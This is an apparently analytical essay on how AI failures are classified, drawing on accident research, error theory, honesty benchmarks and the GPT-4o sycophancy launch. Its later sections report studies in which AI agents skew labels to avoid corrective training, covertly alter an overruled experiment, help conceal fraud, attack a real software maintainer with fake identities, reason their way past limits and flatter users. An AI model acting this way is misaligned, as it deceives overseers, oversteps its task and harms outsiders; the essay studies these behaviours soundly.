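Barassi (2024), in *Toward a theory of AI errors*, draws on philosophy and anthropology to argue that AI failures come from "erroneous knowledge production". On her account, the fault lies in how people and systems characterise things and connect them, and it exists before any particular false answer appears. Developers and journalists say that a language model hallucinates when it presents a false statement as fact. Barassi rejects the word's suggestion of a glitch in a system that otherwise knows what is true. She writes that computer scientists treat AI failure as something they can predict and learn from, whereas she treats it as a social reality that also depends on inequality, commercial pressure and everyday political conflict.

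The way developers train language models supports part of this argument. Campolo (2026) explains in *Why We Should Take Errors Seriously in the Age of AI* that the target in training is the correct element in a sequence of words. A model produces true and false sentences by the same process of prediction, so it can invent a reference without malfunctioning. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* objects to "hallucination" for a similar reason and proposes "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without concern for truth.

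Flawed knowledge can enter a system before anyone runs it. Ananny describes how British accident investigators found that software at the airline TUI classed every passenger registered as "Miss" as a child. It assumed that each weighed about 77 pounds instead of the adult figure of about 152, so with 40 such women on board, the aircraft would have been 3,000 pounds heavier than calculated. The software correctly applied a wrong rule, and the investigators attributed the error to cultural differences in how people understand "Miss".

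Barassi's theory explains this kind of failure well, but almost any failure involves some mischaracterisation, so the theory is too general to give a developer much help in deciding what to correct. Hallucinations come from a model's ordinary operation, but their number is not necessarily fixed. Developers can change the training, or have the model look up its references, and then count how many false references remain.

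Barassi's research is also better evidence about public debate over AI errors than about their causes. The Human Error Project, which she leads at the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland, spent two years analysing 520 news articles from Britain, France and Germany about AI errors in profiling people. By her account, the project also planned 100 interviews with people in civil society organisations and the media, and with technology entrepreneurs critical of the industry. These methods can show how people understand and argue about AI errors, but researchers would still have to examine a particular model and its data to find out why it failed.

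### Who takes the blame

The exam software's vendor expected students to compensate for its detector's weakness. After a serious accident, the person nearest the machine may take the blame, becoming what Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, calls a "moral crumple zone". The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, but here the human protects the technology's reputation. Elish drew on accident reports, histories and mainly American press coverage of well-known accidents.

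Newspapers blamed the operators within two weeks of the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. The operators had made serious errors, including shutting off pumps that would have cooled the reactor. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level the operators needed to know, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full and gave them a false reading.

The machine was more confusing in the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, which killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, and the automation handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose, which put the plane into a stall. When the angle became extreme, the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Each time a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the warning started again. The two pilots' controls were not mechanically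 linked, so neither could feel that the other was steering the opposite way.

American news reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion. Elish traces part of the problem to the rules for certifying autopilots, under which an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. The rules covered mechanical failure but had no category for a failed handover. Once investigators had ruled out an autopilot malfunction, only the pilots were left to blame. This gap in the error typology shifted responsibility to the pilots from another part of the system.

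People can also assign blame before they have the evidence. Within days of the Uber crash in 2018, the local police chief said that the company would probably not be at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. Two months later, federal investigators reported that the software had misclassified the pedestrian and that the car's built-in emergency braking had been disabled while Uber's software was driving.

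Elish chose these accidents to develop a concept and did not measure how often operators take too much of the blame. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The press and the courts focused on the manufacturer instead of the technicians. Elish suggests this was because the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already found the software error, and because the machine had given the technicians no sign that anything was wrong. Operators are therefore most exposed to blame when an accident is sudden and public, and when they seem to have had a chance to prevent it.

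### Do groups of people disagree?

Case studies can show two people disagreeing about an event, but not how often people disagree about an AI system's answers or whether their views differ by group. Evaluators can measure both by asking people from several groups to rate the same answers as safe or unsafe.

Majority voting, the usual way of combining ratings, would hide the result. Suppose 100 people rate an answer about a religious custom, and 20 of them belong to the religion. If 15 of those 20 call the answer unsafe, and 16 of the other 80 do, the total is 31 out of 100. The majority vote labels the answer safe, although three-quarters of the raters who belong to the religion disagree. A model that gives this answer would pass the test, and nobody could tell from its score that the raters had disagreed.

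People within a group also disagree, so a difference between groups is not enough to show that group membership explains it. If 5 of 10 people in one group and 3 of 10 in another call an answer unsafe, the gap is 20 percentage points with a standard error of about 21, so it could easily be chance. With 200 people in each group and the same proportions, the standard error falls to about 5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Most safety benchmarks have hundreds of items, and getting hundreds of ratings for each would be expensive. Evaluators can combine items on the same subject, but they may then miss a group's objection to one answer.

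The agreement figures benchmark makers usually publish don't address this question. The two physicians who applied Gringras's rubric worked from the same written standard, and patients might have agreed with each other just as well on a different verdict. The five scoring procedures that Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared used different definitions of harm, so the disagreement among their results isn't evidence about how groups of people differ.

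### A wrong dose is wrong whoever judges it

Suppose a 12-kilogram child needs 10 milligrams of a drug per kilogram, or 120 milligrams, and a model recommends 1,200 milligrams. The overdose would harm the child even if the parent, the hospital and the developer all considered the answer acceptable. So the claim that an event becomes an error when someone with standing calls it one is false here, at least as an account of what makes the dose wrong.

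The claim that error is a judgement works better as an account of what happens after an error. The Therac-25 overdoses were errors from the first patient onwards, but at first the only sign was that patients reported pain. How soon anyone looked for a fault depended partly on whether staff treated those reports as evidence of one. Detecting an error can also take skill. Lin and Jackson quote an account of Arctic fieldwork in which researchers push a probe into the ground until it hits frozen soil. Rock stops the probe too, and newcomers need an experienced colleague to teach them the difference in sound and feel. Training determines who can detect the mistake, but the probe has hit rock whether or not anyone notices.

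The stronger version of the claim also creates a problem for the researchers who make it. Ananny writes that algorithmic mistakes are "not found but made", yet Ananny and Hudson also say that some people suffer breakdowns more than others. They can argue that an institution ignored a group's suffering only if the failure occurred before anyone with power acknowledged it. Otherwise the company with the most standing would always be right. Tesla, for example, defended aggressive versions of its driving software as a way to improve its autopilot, so what other drivers might call an error became part of the plan. Mark Zuckerberg did the opposite when he ended Facebook's fact-checking programme, saying it made too many mistakes. A more defensible version is that standing determines which failures an organisation recognises, records and repairs.

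For some failures, people's judgement decides whether there was an error. Whether a joke demeans a group depends partly on how members of that group understand it, and whether 2 metres of peat deserves protection depends on what the protection is for. In other cases, people have to judge because they can't observe the answer. Cearns (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, describes a British local authority that used machine learning to predict which children were at risk at home. If social workers visit a family because of a warning and no mistreatment follows, the warning may have been a false alarm or the visit may have prevented the harm, and the family's record looks the same either way.

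### Turning judgements into tests

Twitter's experience with its image-cropping algorithm suggests how evaluators could use this view. Users posted examples in which the algorithm chose white faces over Black ones. An internal audit found a racial difference, and Twitter stopped using the algorithm. It then held an open competition to find other biases. Meunier and colleagues recount that the entries revealed harms to groups that Twitter's earlier work had not addressed, including veterans, religious groups, disabled people, elderly people and people who write in non-Western languages.

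The competition gave Twitter new error categories, which its engineers could then test for by ordinary methods. It did not show how often each harm occurred, and it depended on who chose to enter. Public complaints similarly depend on who chooses to post them. Meunier and colleagues searched Twitter, Instagram and Facebook for posts with hashtags such as #AIfail, and they acknowledge that English hashtags on global platforms give a very partial picture. Field studies can reach people who never post a complaint, though in far smaller numbers.

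Evaluators can often turn what people tell them into a fixed target. The clinic, for example, could interview patients and add a field for carers' hours. But it would have to repeat the interviews periodically, because patients' needs change and a target based on last year's answers could miss new problems.

This approach gives evaluators no obvious place to stop. Ananny's task force began with a face detector and could have gone on to examine the university's business model. Evaluation budgets are limited, so someone has to decide which groups to consult and how far to follow their objections. That person's standing shapes the results.

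Consultation also can't reconcile conflicting standards. Suppose the peat-mapping program classifies 100 sites: 30 with at least 3 metres of peat, 40 with between 1 and 3 metres, and 30 with less than 1 metre. If it marks only the deepest 30 for protection, its error rate is 0% under the regulation and 40% under the scientist's rule. The average, 20%, isn't the error rate under either standard. Evaluators can report both figures with the standard used for each, but the government still has to decide which peat to protect.

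## Whether an AI system's intent should count in classifying its failures

People often judge a failure partly by what the person responsible intended. The senior surgeons Bosk studied forgave a trainee's badly tied stitch but not an attempt to hide a complication. AI safety researchers make a similar distinction when they separate harm a user wanted from harm an AI system caused, and ask whether the system caused it knowingly.

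### Google DeepMind's four areas

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's plan for preventing AI from doing severe harm to humanity. It groups the possible causes of such harm into four areas, mainly by which actor, if any, has bad intentions.

| Area | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user deliberately gets the AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent | A hacker uses it to attack critical infrastructure |
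| Misalignment | The AI system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend | It gives convincing answers that it knows are wrong |
| Mistakes | The AI system causes harm without knowing that it will | An agent running a power grid overloads a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance |
| Structural risks | Harm comes from many people, organisations and AI systems interacting, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it | AI systems gradually take over political and economic decisions |

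The plan covers only misuse and misalignment, which both involve an adversary. Shah and colleagues argue that when nobody is working against the safeguards, ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and releasing a system in stages, greatly reduces the risk. They add that it has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, though they admit this is partly because "severe" is such a high bar. Two likely exceptions are research that produces a dangerous technology before anyone recognises the danger, and military uses, where competition may push people to deploy a system despite the risks. They leave out structural risks because each tends to need its own remedy, often a new norm or institution, which an AI developer can't create alone.

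Perrow's theory gives a reason to doubt the argument about mistakes, since it predicts serious accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems even when everyone wants the systems to be safe. Many of the organisational failures in *Unsafe at any AUC* would count as structural risks, so they too fall outside the plan. The four areas determine which failures the plan addresses, though Shah and colleagues don't present them as a complete or exclusive classification. For example, a misaligned system could recruit a criminal to help it, which would combine misalignment with misuse.

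The word "knowingly" has an unusually broad meaning here. An AI system's behaviour is misaligned if it causes harm for "intrinsic reasons" that its designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system or its training. It is enough that researchers could train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to detect the reason, even if the model cannot put it into words. A system that rejects more loan applications from a minority group is misaligned if part of the model changes its assessment according to group membership. A joke about death that upsets a user at a funeral is a mistake if nobody told the system about the funeral, because the reason for the harm is outside the system.

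Misalignment in this sense doesn't require intention as people usually understand it, since nobody supposes that the loan model wants to hurt anyone. This definition also makes the label depend on facts that users can't see. Shah and colleagues class an AI system's advice to put glue on pizza as a mistake, because the system failed to recognise that its source was sarcastic. If a probe showed that the model had represented the source as sarcastic, the same advice would seem to count as misalignment.

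### Other ways of dividing the risks

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large group of experts, divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions include unreliable systems and loss of control. Systemic risks include effects on jobs and human autonomy. A person's intent therefore distinguishes malicious use from the other two categories, but none of the three is defined by an AI system's intent. An assistant that invents a reference and an agent that evades its operators both count as malfunctions. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the previous edition, notes that the earlier report described malfunctions as leading to "unintended harm". That phrase fits the invented reference better than it fits an agent that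 works against its operators.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, Anthropic, 2026) makes a finer division for AI agents. In harmful compliance, the model carries out a user's harmful request. In agentic misalignment, it acts on a motivation of its own, against the user's instructions.

In one simulation by Lynch and colleagues, a founder who is closing his company wants to hide a $35,000 payment to himself from investors. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 sent the investors misleading figures and rewrote the record of the payment, which is harmful compliance. In another, it reported the founder to the company's lawyer and then warned investors after he had told it to stop. Lynch and colleagues count this second response as misalignment despite the good motive. The model might have been wrong about the founder's guilt, and under OpenAI's published rules, its models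 should refuse to help rather than act as enforcers.

### Why intent might matter

An AI system that fails deliberately may adapt to the checks meant to catch it. Suppose the invented clinic's agent gets 50 of its 1,000 bookings wrong because of a faulty rule, and staff check every tenth booking. They will find about five errors, enough to notice the problem. If the agent wanted to hide its errors and could tell which bookings staff would check, it could make errors only in the others. Staff would then find none, even if they checked twice as many, as long as the agent could still tell which ones. For this reason, Shah and colleagues want developers to treat a possibly misaligned model like an untrusted insider, limiting its access and monitoring it closely.

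The right remedy for one kind of failure can make another worse. Making a model more capable should reduce its mistakes, but it would make a misaligned model more dangerous. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many techniques for aligning AI with people's goals plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A developer who counted all harmful outputs together might not notice one risk rising as the other fell.

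Lynch and colleagues found labelling errors that depended on how the label would be used. They asked models to label whether another model had followed its operator's instructions. In all 18 transcripts, the other model had refused for ethical reasons, such as not wanting to assist mass surveillance, so the right label was always "non-compliant". When told that developers would use this label to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of 90 attempts. When told that the other label would lead to this training instead, its error rate fell to 3.3%. The transcripts were the same in both cases, so an inability to understand them can't explain the difference.

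Some models also got around a correction. The researchers tightened the definition so that any refusal counted as non-compliance, whatever its motive. Wrong labels from Claude Mythos Preview fell from 85.6% to 6.7%, mostly because it now declined to give a valid label, which Anthropic's rules for its models permit. But in one case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept the wrong label on the grounds that the real "operator" was Anthropic. The researchers had chosen transcripts about issues that Claude models tend to treat as morally important, so the lower rates for other companies' models don't show that those models are more reliable judges.

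### Why it might not

Intent is hard to establish. When GPT-5.5 rewrote the founder's records, it never wrote that it was helping to conceal fraud, although it had seen the payment and a lawyer's instruction not to send the notice. It recognised the problem and refused in a neighbouring run, but that does not show that it recognised the problem in the run where it helped. The model's written reasoning is the most direct evidence available, but Lynch and colleagues treat even that cautiously.

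The harm can also be the same whatever the model intended. The investors would have received the same false figures if GPT-5.5 had simply misread the accounts. If Hägele and colleagues are right that future failures may resemble industrial accidents, a search for bad intentions would miss many of them. Companies also have an incentive to call a failure a "mistake", because that sounds less alarming than "misalignment" and the evidence is often consistent with either.

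These objections are convincing against using intent to decide whether a failure counts, but weaker against using it to choose a remedy. A developer who knows that a model recognised the harm need not spend time teaching it to recognise harm. An evaluator can record what happened first and investigate the reason separately.

### Rules broken with no harm meant

Sorting failures into deliberate harm and honest mistakes leaves out James Reason's violations, such as the busy nurse's decision to skip the second signature.

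Several models did something similar in another simulation by Lynch and colleagues. An agent at an AI company objects to an experiment because it might stop a model from reporting on its own states, but the team overrules the agent. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or changed the experiment without permission in 13 of 20 runs, but told the team each time. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened in 19 of 20 runs and concealed what it had done in 11 of them. The agents apparently meant to prevent harm, so these were violations whether or not the agent admitted them. Concealment made them more serious, because the team could have gone on to use the model, wrongly believing that the experiment had changed it.

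The disclosed interventions fit poorly into Google DeepMind's areas, since misalignment there requires harm and a brief delay to an experiment may cause little. Treating rule-breaking and harm as separate questions solves this problem. It also suggests looking at the conditions that led the agent to break the rule, as a human factors researcher would for the nurse. When Lynch and colleagues added an explicit option to decline in their labelling experiment, wrong labels from Opus 4.8 fell from 74.4% to 16.7%, even with the original, looser definition. The models that used this option still gave no correct labels, but readers of the results would know that a judge had declined.

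### Separating a lie from a false belief

A false statement can come from ignorance or dishonesty, and a test that compares it only with the truth can't tell which. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) also compare each statement with what the model says when it has no reason to lie.

Each example concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The evaluators put the model in a situation that rewards a false answer, such as writing publicity for an organisation. Separately, they ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions for yes-or-no propositions. If the neutral answers are consistent, the evaluators treat them as the model's belief. A second language model converts each reply into a value for the proposition, and a program compares the values.

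| Neutral answer | Answer under pressure | Belief | Statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Above 5% | Accurate | Honest |
| Above 5% | Not above 5% | Accurate | Lie |
| Not above 5% | Not above 5% | Inaccurate | Honest |
| Not above 5% | Above 5% | Inaccurate | Lie |

In the last case, the model counts as lying even though its statement is true, because the statement contradicts the model's apparent belief. An ordinary accuracy test would mark that answer correct.

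Among the leading models of early 2025, lying rates ranged from 26.6% of examples for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Repeating each prompt ten times exposed more dishonesty. GPT-4o lied in 44.5% of examples when prompted once, and lied at least once in 63.0% of examples when prompted ten times. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the scores are weak evidence of how honest current models are.

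The scoring rule favours models that know less, because evasive replies and cases without a consistent belief don't count as lies, and the main honesty score is the share of examples without a lie. A Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters scored 86.9%, compared with 73.4% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But the Llama model gave explicitly honest answers in 13.9% of examples, compared with 47.6% for Claude. The scoring rule matters for the paper's finding that models trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but lied more. When Ren and colleagues excluded examples in which a model had no consistent belief, the link between computing power and lying weakened. It disappeared when they counted whether a model lied at least once in ten attempts.

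To check that their method detects lies, Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o afterwards, outside its assigned role, whether it had lied. Its answers agreed with the MASK benchmark's labels in 83.6% of cases. This is good evidence that the model could usually identify its false statements when asked, but weaker evidence of intent, which the benchmark assumes from the situation and doesn't check separately. Some prompts ask for disinformation, so a "lie" may be harmful compliance with a user's wishes. MASK also covers only explicit falsehoods, so it would miss a model that misled someone by leaving out a fact.

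### Did the model think a real person was simulated?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, investigated the same distinction after one of its own evaluations went wrong. The evaluation, run in July 2026, tested how well agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 unsanctioned actions by agents against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that these occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs. In the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. If there was none, the event was a hazard under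 the OECD's definition, although AISI calls it an incident.

Mythos 5 referred to its targets as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it believed they were characters because it lacked information, the attack would resemble a mistake in Google DeepMind's sense, but it would be misalignment if the model knew they were real. AISI said in August that it could not be certain what the model had understood.

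In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI (2026) replayed the situation from just before the attack. During long tasks, a model works from a summary of its earlier progress. The researchers inserted into this summary as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue in a simulated environment without internet access or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

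After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every observed run, even with all 16 edits. A simple lack of information therefore can't explain the attacks in the replay. If it did, supplying the information should have reduced them.

The result has several possible explanations. The model may have failed to use knowledge it could state when asked, much as a person absorbed in a task can overlook something they know. The models that attacked in the replay considered real-world harm in their written reasoning in only 11% to 57% of attacking runs. Or the model may have doubted the edits. The replay really was a simulation, so a model that suspected this in October would have been right, even though Mythos 5 had been wrong about the maintainer in July. The researchers left OpenAI's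 GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it so often suspected a simulation.

Järviniemi and colleagues favour a third explanation, "motivated reasoning", in which the model reached whatever conclusion allowed it to continue. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave reasons that did not support its answer. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file for AI coding tools, which many human programmers also use. Every clearly invalid reason they found favoured the view that the maintainer was simulated. Less capable Anthropic models gave fewer such reasons, so a general lack of ability is an unlikely cause. The researchers suspect that training to complete tasks is responsible, but they had no access to its details. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the model wanted to hurt anyone.

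A direct prohibition had much more effect than the facts did. When the researchers added a section telling the model not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12%). With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, but it is clearly below the rate without the prohibition. AISI hadn't included such an instruction in July because it thought models trained to respect people's intentions wouldn't need one. Mythos 5 may therefore have been treating anything not forbidden as allowed. The three remaining attacks look more like violations, unless the model didn't believe the instruction was genuine.

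Other models behaved similarly. Six of the seven in the replay often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would cause real harm. But the size of this gap depended on what the researchers asked. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of it in just three models.

They also ran eight models through 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. Those two look equally safe if only attacks are counted, but they gave different reasons for stopping. Opus 5.5 mostly cited harm or the limits of the task, while GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles and might attack if these disappeared. Opus 5.5's safety is uncertain too, because newer Anthropic models more often suspected that they were in an alignment test.

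A false belief can also come from the people running a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. An investigator would have to examine the test's configuration as well as the models' reasoning.

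Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation. They point out that one of Anthropic's monitoring systems would probably have missed a separate incident involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning made its actions appear justified. A monitor that looks for stated bad intentions can fail in this way, so it also needs to compare the model's actions with the limits of its task.

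## Whether the choice of typology changes what is found

Accident researchers have directly studied whether the way investigators classify causes affects which causes they find. Their work is relevant to AI evaluation because investigators and evaluators face some of the same choices, such as what to treat as the thing that failed and how far from the event to look for causes.

### What investigation manuals tell people to look for

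Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009), in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, examined eight manuals for accident investigators. Any such manual contains an accident model, a set of assumptions about how accidents happen and which factors matter. All eight used what the researchers call complex linear models, in which several lines of cause and effect combine to produce the accident. James Reason's account, in which active failures combine with latent conditions, is a well-known example. The manuals generally directed investigators to people, technology, organisations and information.

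Lundberg and colleagues concluded that the causes investigators find reflect the accident model they started with, which is the principle in the paper's title. They added a second principle, "What-You-Find-Is-What-You-Fix", because each cause typically became a specific problem to fix. If both principles hold, an organisation's choice of manual partly determines what it will fix after future accidents.

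Manuals are weaker evidence than an experiment because they show what their writers want investigators to look for, and investigators may do something else. Since all eight manuals are based on the same general type of model, comparing them also can't show what investigators using a different type would have found.

Cedergren and Petersen (2011), in *Prerequisites for learning from accident investigations*, explain how a model could have this effect. Every cause has earlier causes, so investigators have to stop somewhere, and where they stop is somewhat arbitrary. In the invented clinic, one investigator might stop at the agent's wrong rule about opening hours and another at the budget for checking staff. Cedergren and Petersen attribute such choices to both the method and the investigator's own understanding of accidents.

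Investigators already differ in their views on what causes accidents before they consult a manual. In *The context and habits of accident investigation practices*, a survey of 108 Swedish investigators in health care, transport, nuclear power and rescue services, respondents disagreed about how far the "human factor" was the dominant cause. *Learning from accident investigations* compares investigation reports from three countries and finds that most of the causes they identified were at the micro level, the opposite end of the scale from regulation and relations between organisations. The investigators may have stopped early, or most of the causes may really have been at that level.

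The available remedies can also influence which causes investigators report. For *What you find is not always what you fix* (2010), Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 22 Swedish investigators about what kept them from the ideal of finding the causes first and then fixing them. Most of the obstacles were more like the factors behind organisational accidents than like faulty reasoning. Many investigations stopped at "preventable causes", those for which somebody could offer a practical remedy. A database built from such reports would contain few causes that are expensive or politically difficult to remove, and a reader could easily conclude that such causes are rare.

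### One accident, several methods

A better test is to analyse the same accident with different methods. Salmon, Cornelissen and Trotter (2012), in *Systems-based accident analysis methods*, did this for the drowning of six students and their teacher on a guided walk in New Zealand's Mangatepopo gorge. Separate analysts used HFACS (the four-level classification from aviation), Leveson's STAMP, and AcciMap. AcciMap, a type of diagram developed by Rasmussen, arranges the decisions and events behind an accident by level, from equipment at the bottom to government at the top, with arrows to show what influenced what.

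The three analyses differed significantly, although all three methods treat accidents as products of a complex system. Salmon and colleagues recommended a modified AcciMap that includes a list of failure types for the industry concerned. But separate analysts did the work, so some of the differences may have come from the analysts rather than the methods. To distinguish the two effects, researchers need to know how much two analysts differ when they use the same method.

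*Four studies, two methods, one accident* (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2018) compares four analyses of the sinking of the South Korean ferry Sewol, two made with AcciMap and two with STAMP. The causes identified in the two STAMP analyses overlapped by 65%, and those in the two AcciMap analyses by 38%. The overlap between a STAMP analysis and an AcciMap analysis was as low as 8%. The choice of method therefore seems to matter, since analysts using different methods differed more than analysts using the same one.

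Four studies is a very small sample, and the percentages depend on how researchers decide whether two differently worded causes are the same. The earlier conference version, *Four studies, two methods and one accident* (2017), reported overlaps of 61% for STAMP and 31% for AcciMap, and concluded that the recommendations reflected each analyst's focus and knowledge. In the later version, the STAMP analysts made a wider range of recommendations across several levels, while the AcciMap analysts mostly addressed the system as a whole.

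Another way to separate the effect of the method from the effect of the analyst is to have one team use all the methods. In *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, Stanton, Salmon and colleagues applied eight methods to Uber's fatal collision in 2018. They judged that only AcciMap and STAMP guide an analyst through all six levels of the road transport system, from equipment to government. Most of the others covered four levels, and one covered three. The remedy depends on the level. For the driver, they suggest putting phones in the glovebox before the car moves, and for state government, requiring permits for road tests.

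They recommended AcciMap for British road investigations, but they acknowledge that its good performance on one set of criteria is perhaps no surprise. Those criteria were Rasmussen's own principles of how accidents happen, so part of the standard for choosing between typologies came from the same theory as AcciMap. A single team also carries what it learned from one method into the next, which could make the eight analyses look more alike than they would in practice.

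### How far analysts agree

Analysts agree fairly well when they only sort causes that someone else has found. Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016), in *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, asked 125 safety professionals to classify 95 causes from real industrial accidents, five for each of the 19 HFACS categories. The professionals agreed reliably with one another, and slightly more with their own earlier answers when they repeated the task two weeks later. The researchers included Wiegmann and Shappell, who created HFACS. In *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, these two and Cohen reviewed 14 papers and found that most reported acceptable agreement. Coders in those studies typically grouped causes that an earlier investigation had identified.

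Raters find it harder to agree on which causes apply to an accident than on which do not. In *HFACS with an additional layer of granularity* (2008), O'Connor gave 123 naval aviators two accident scenarios and a military version of HFACS with 147 detailed codes. The aviators mostly agreed about which codes did not apply, but agreement fell below an acceptable level for the codes that at least half of them thought did apply. A high overall agreement figure would therefore be misleading, as it would be for labels that rarely apply to agents' transcripts.

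*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) reports a more demanding test of three methods: AcciMap, AcciNet (a newer method based on networks of tasks), and a version of STAMP for past accidents. Thirty safety professionals and researchers analysed the Uber collision with each method and repeated the work four weeks later. The study measured how many of each person's second set of choices matched the first, and also compared ten of the more experienced participants with each other.

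| Method | Same person, four weeks apart (mean) | Different people (median) |
|---|---|---|
| AcciMap | 56% | 42% |
| STAMP | 54% | 57% |
| AcciNet | 55% | 42% |

Every method fell well short of the 80% agreement that the researchers considered acceptable. Agreement was lowest for AcciMap's arrows. Different people agreed on only about 27% of the connections between causes, and even the same person repeating the analysis reproduced only 36%. Most participants were new to the methods and had one hour for each analysis, so experienced investigators might be more consistent. But participants were given a list of causes and only had to place, connect or classify them. They would probably have disagreed more if they had also had to find the causes.

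In a health care study by Igene, Johnson and Long (2022), described in the same paper, three teams drew AcciMaps of the same case and agreed more about causes close to the event than about organisational ones. If this holds generally, evaluators who want high agreement will tend to prefer typologies that focus on causes close to the output, regardless of where the important causes are.

To settle the question, researchers would have to give investigators the same raw evidence, assign them a method at random and let them find the causes themselves. None of these researchers did that. Their results make it likely that the method changes what investigators find, but the investigator's own habits may matter nearly as much. AI evaluators can sometimes run a cleaner comparison, as Khan and Hadfield-Menell did when they scored the same model answers with five procedures.

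### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI has published an unusually full account of a failure its own tests missed. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in its chatbot ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model was noticeably more sycophantic: it flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT gave affirmations celebrating hunger to a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for them.

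Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated evaluations of mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. It also ran safety evaluations, which could block a launch. These dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, though they included sensitive questions about topics such as suicide and health. OpenAI also tests its most advanced models for severe risks such as help with biological weapons. None of the launch evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, including emotional reliance, but had not yet made that work part of the launch process.

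Expert testers also talked to the model, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Nobody had explicitly told them to look for sycophancy, but some were concerned about a change in tone and style, and some said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. The company compared it with the old one using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. These users seemed to like the update.

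OpenAI then had to weigh good scores against a few testers' impressions. It launched the update because of positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting the problem. OpenAI had added a new reward to the update's training, based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its early assessment was that this reward probably encouraged agreeable answers. The company then used the same type of rating to judge the result, so a model that had learned to win approval would score well whether or not its advice was good.

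### Four diagnoses of one launch

Each tradition can explain this failure, and each explanation leads to a different remedy and a different test.

| Tradition | Cause | Remedy | Test that could have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | Training rewarded approval too much | Rebalance the reward signals | Prompts with false or risky claims, where agreement counts as an error |
| Human factors | Users had no cue that the model's agreement meant little | Have the model state doubts and objections | A trial that records what people decide after asking for advice |
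| Sociology of organisations | Testers' doubts could not outweigh good scores | Let concerns about behaviour block a launch | A rehearsal that sends a deliberately flattering model through the launch review |
| Anthropology of AI | OpenAI treated users' immediate approval as the verdict | Give weight to later judgements and to other people's | Interviews with users over several weeks, and with people close to them |

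The machine learning diagnosis has the most direct support. OpenAI believes that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. In the terms of Hägele and colleagues, this is bias from the gap between the training objective and what the developers intended. A developer could test for it with little effort by putting a few hundred doubtful claims to the old and new versions and comparing how often each agreed. Testing single messages might not be enough, though. OpenAI admits in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published earlier the same week, that it did not fully consider how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time.

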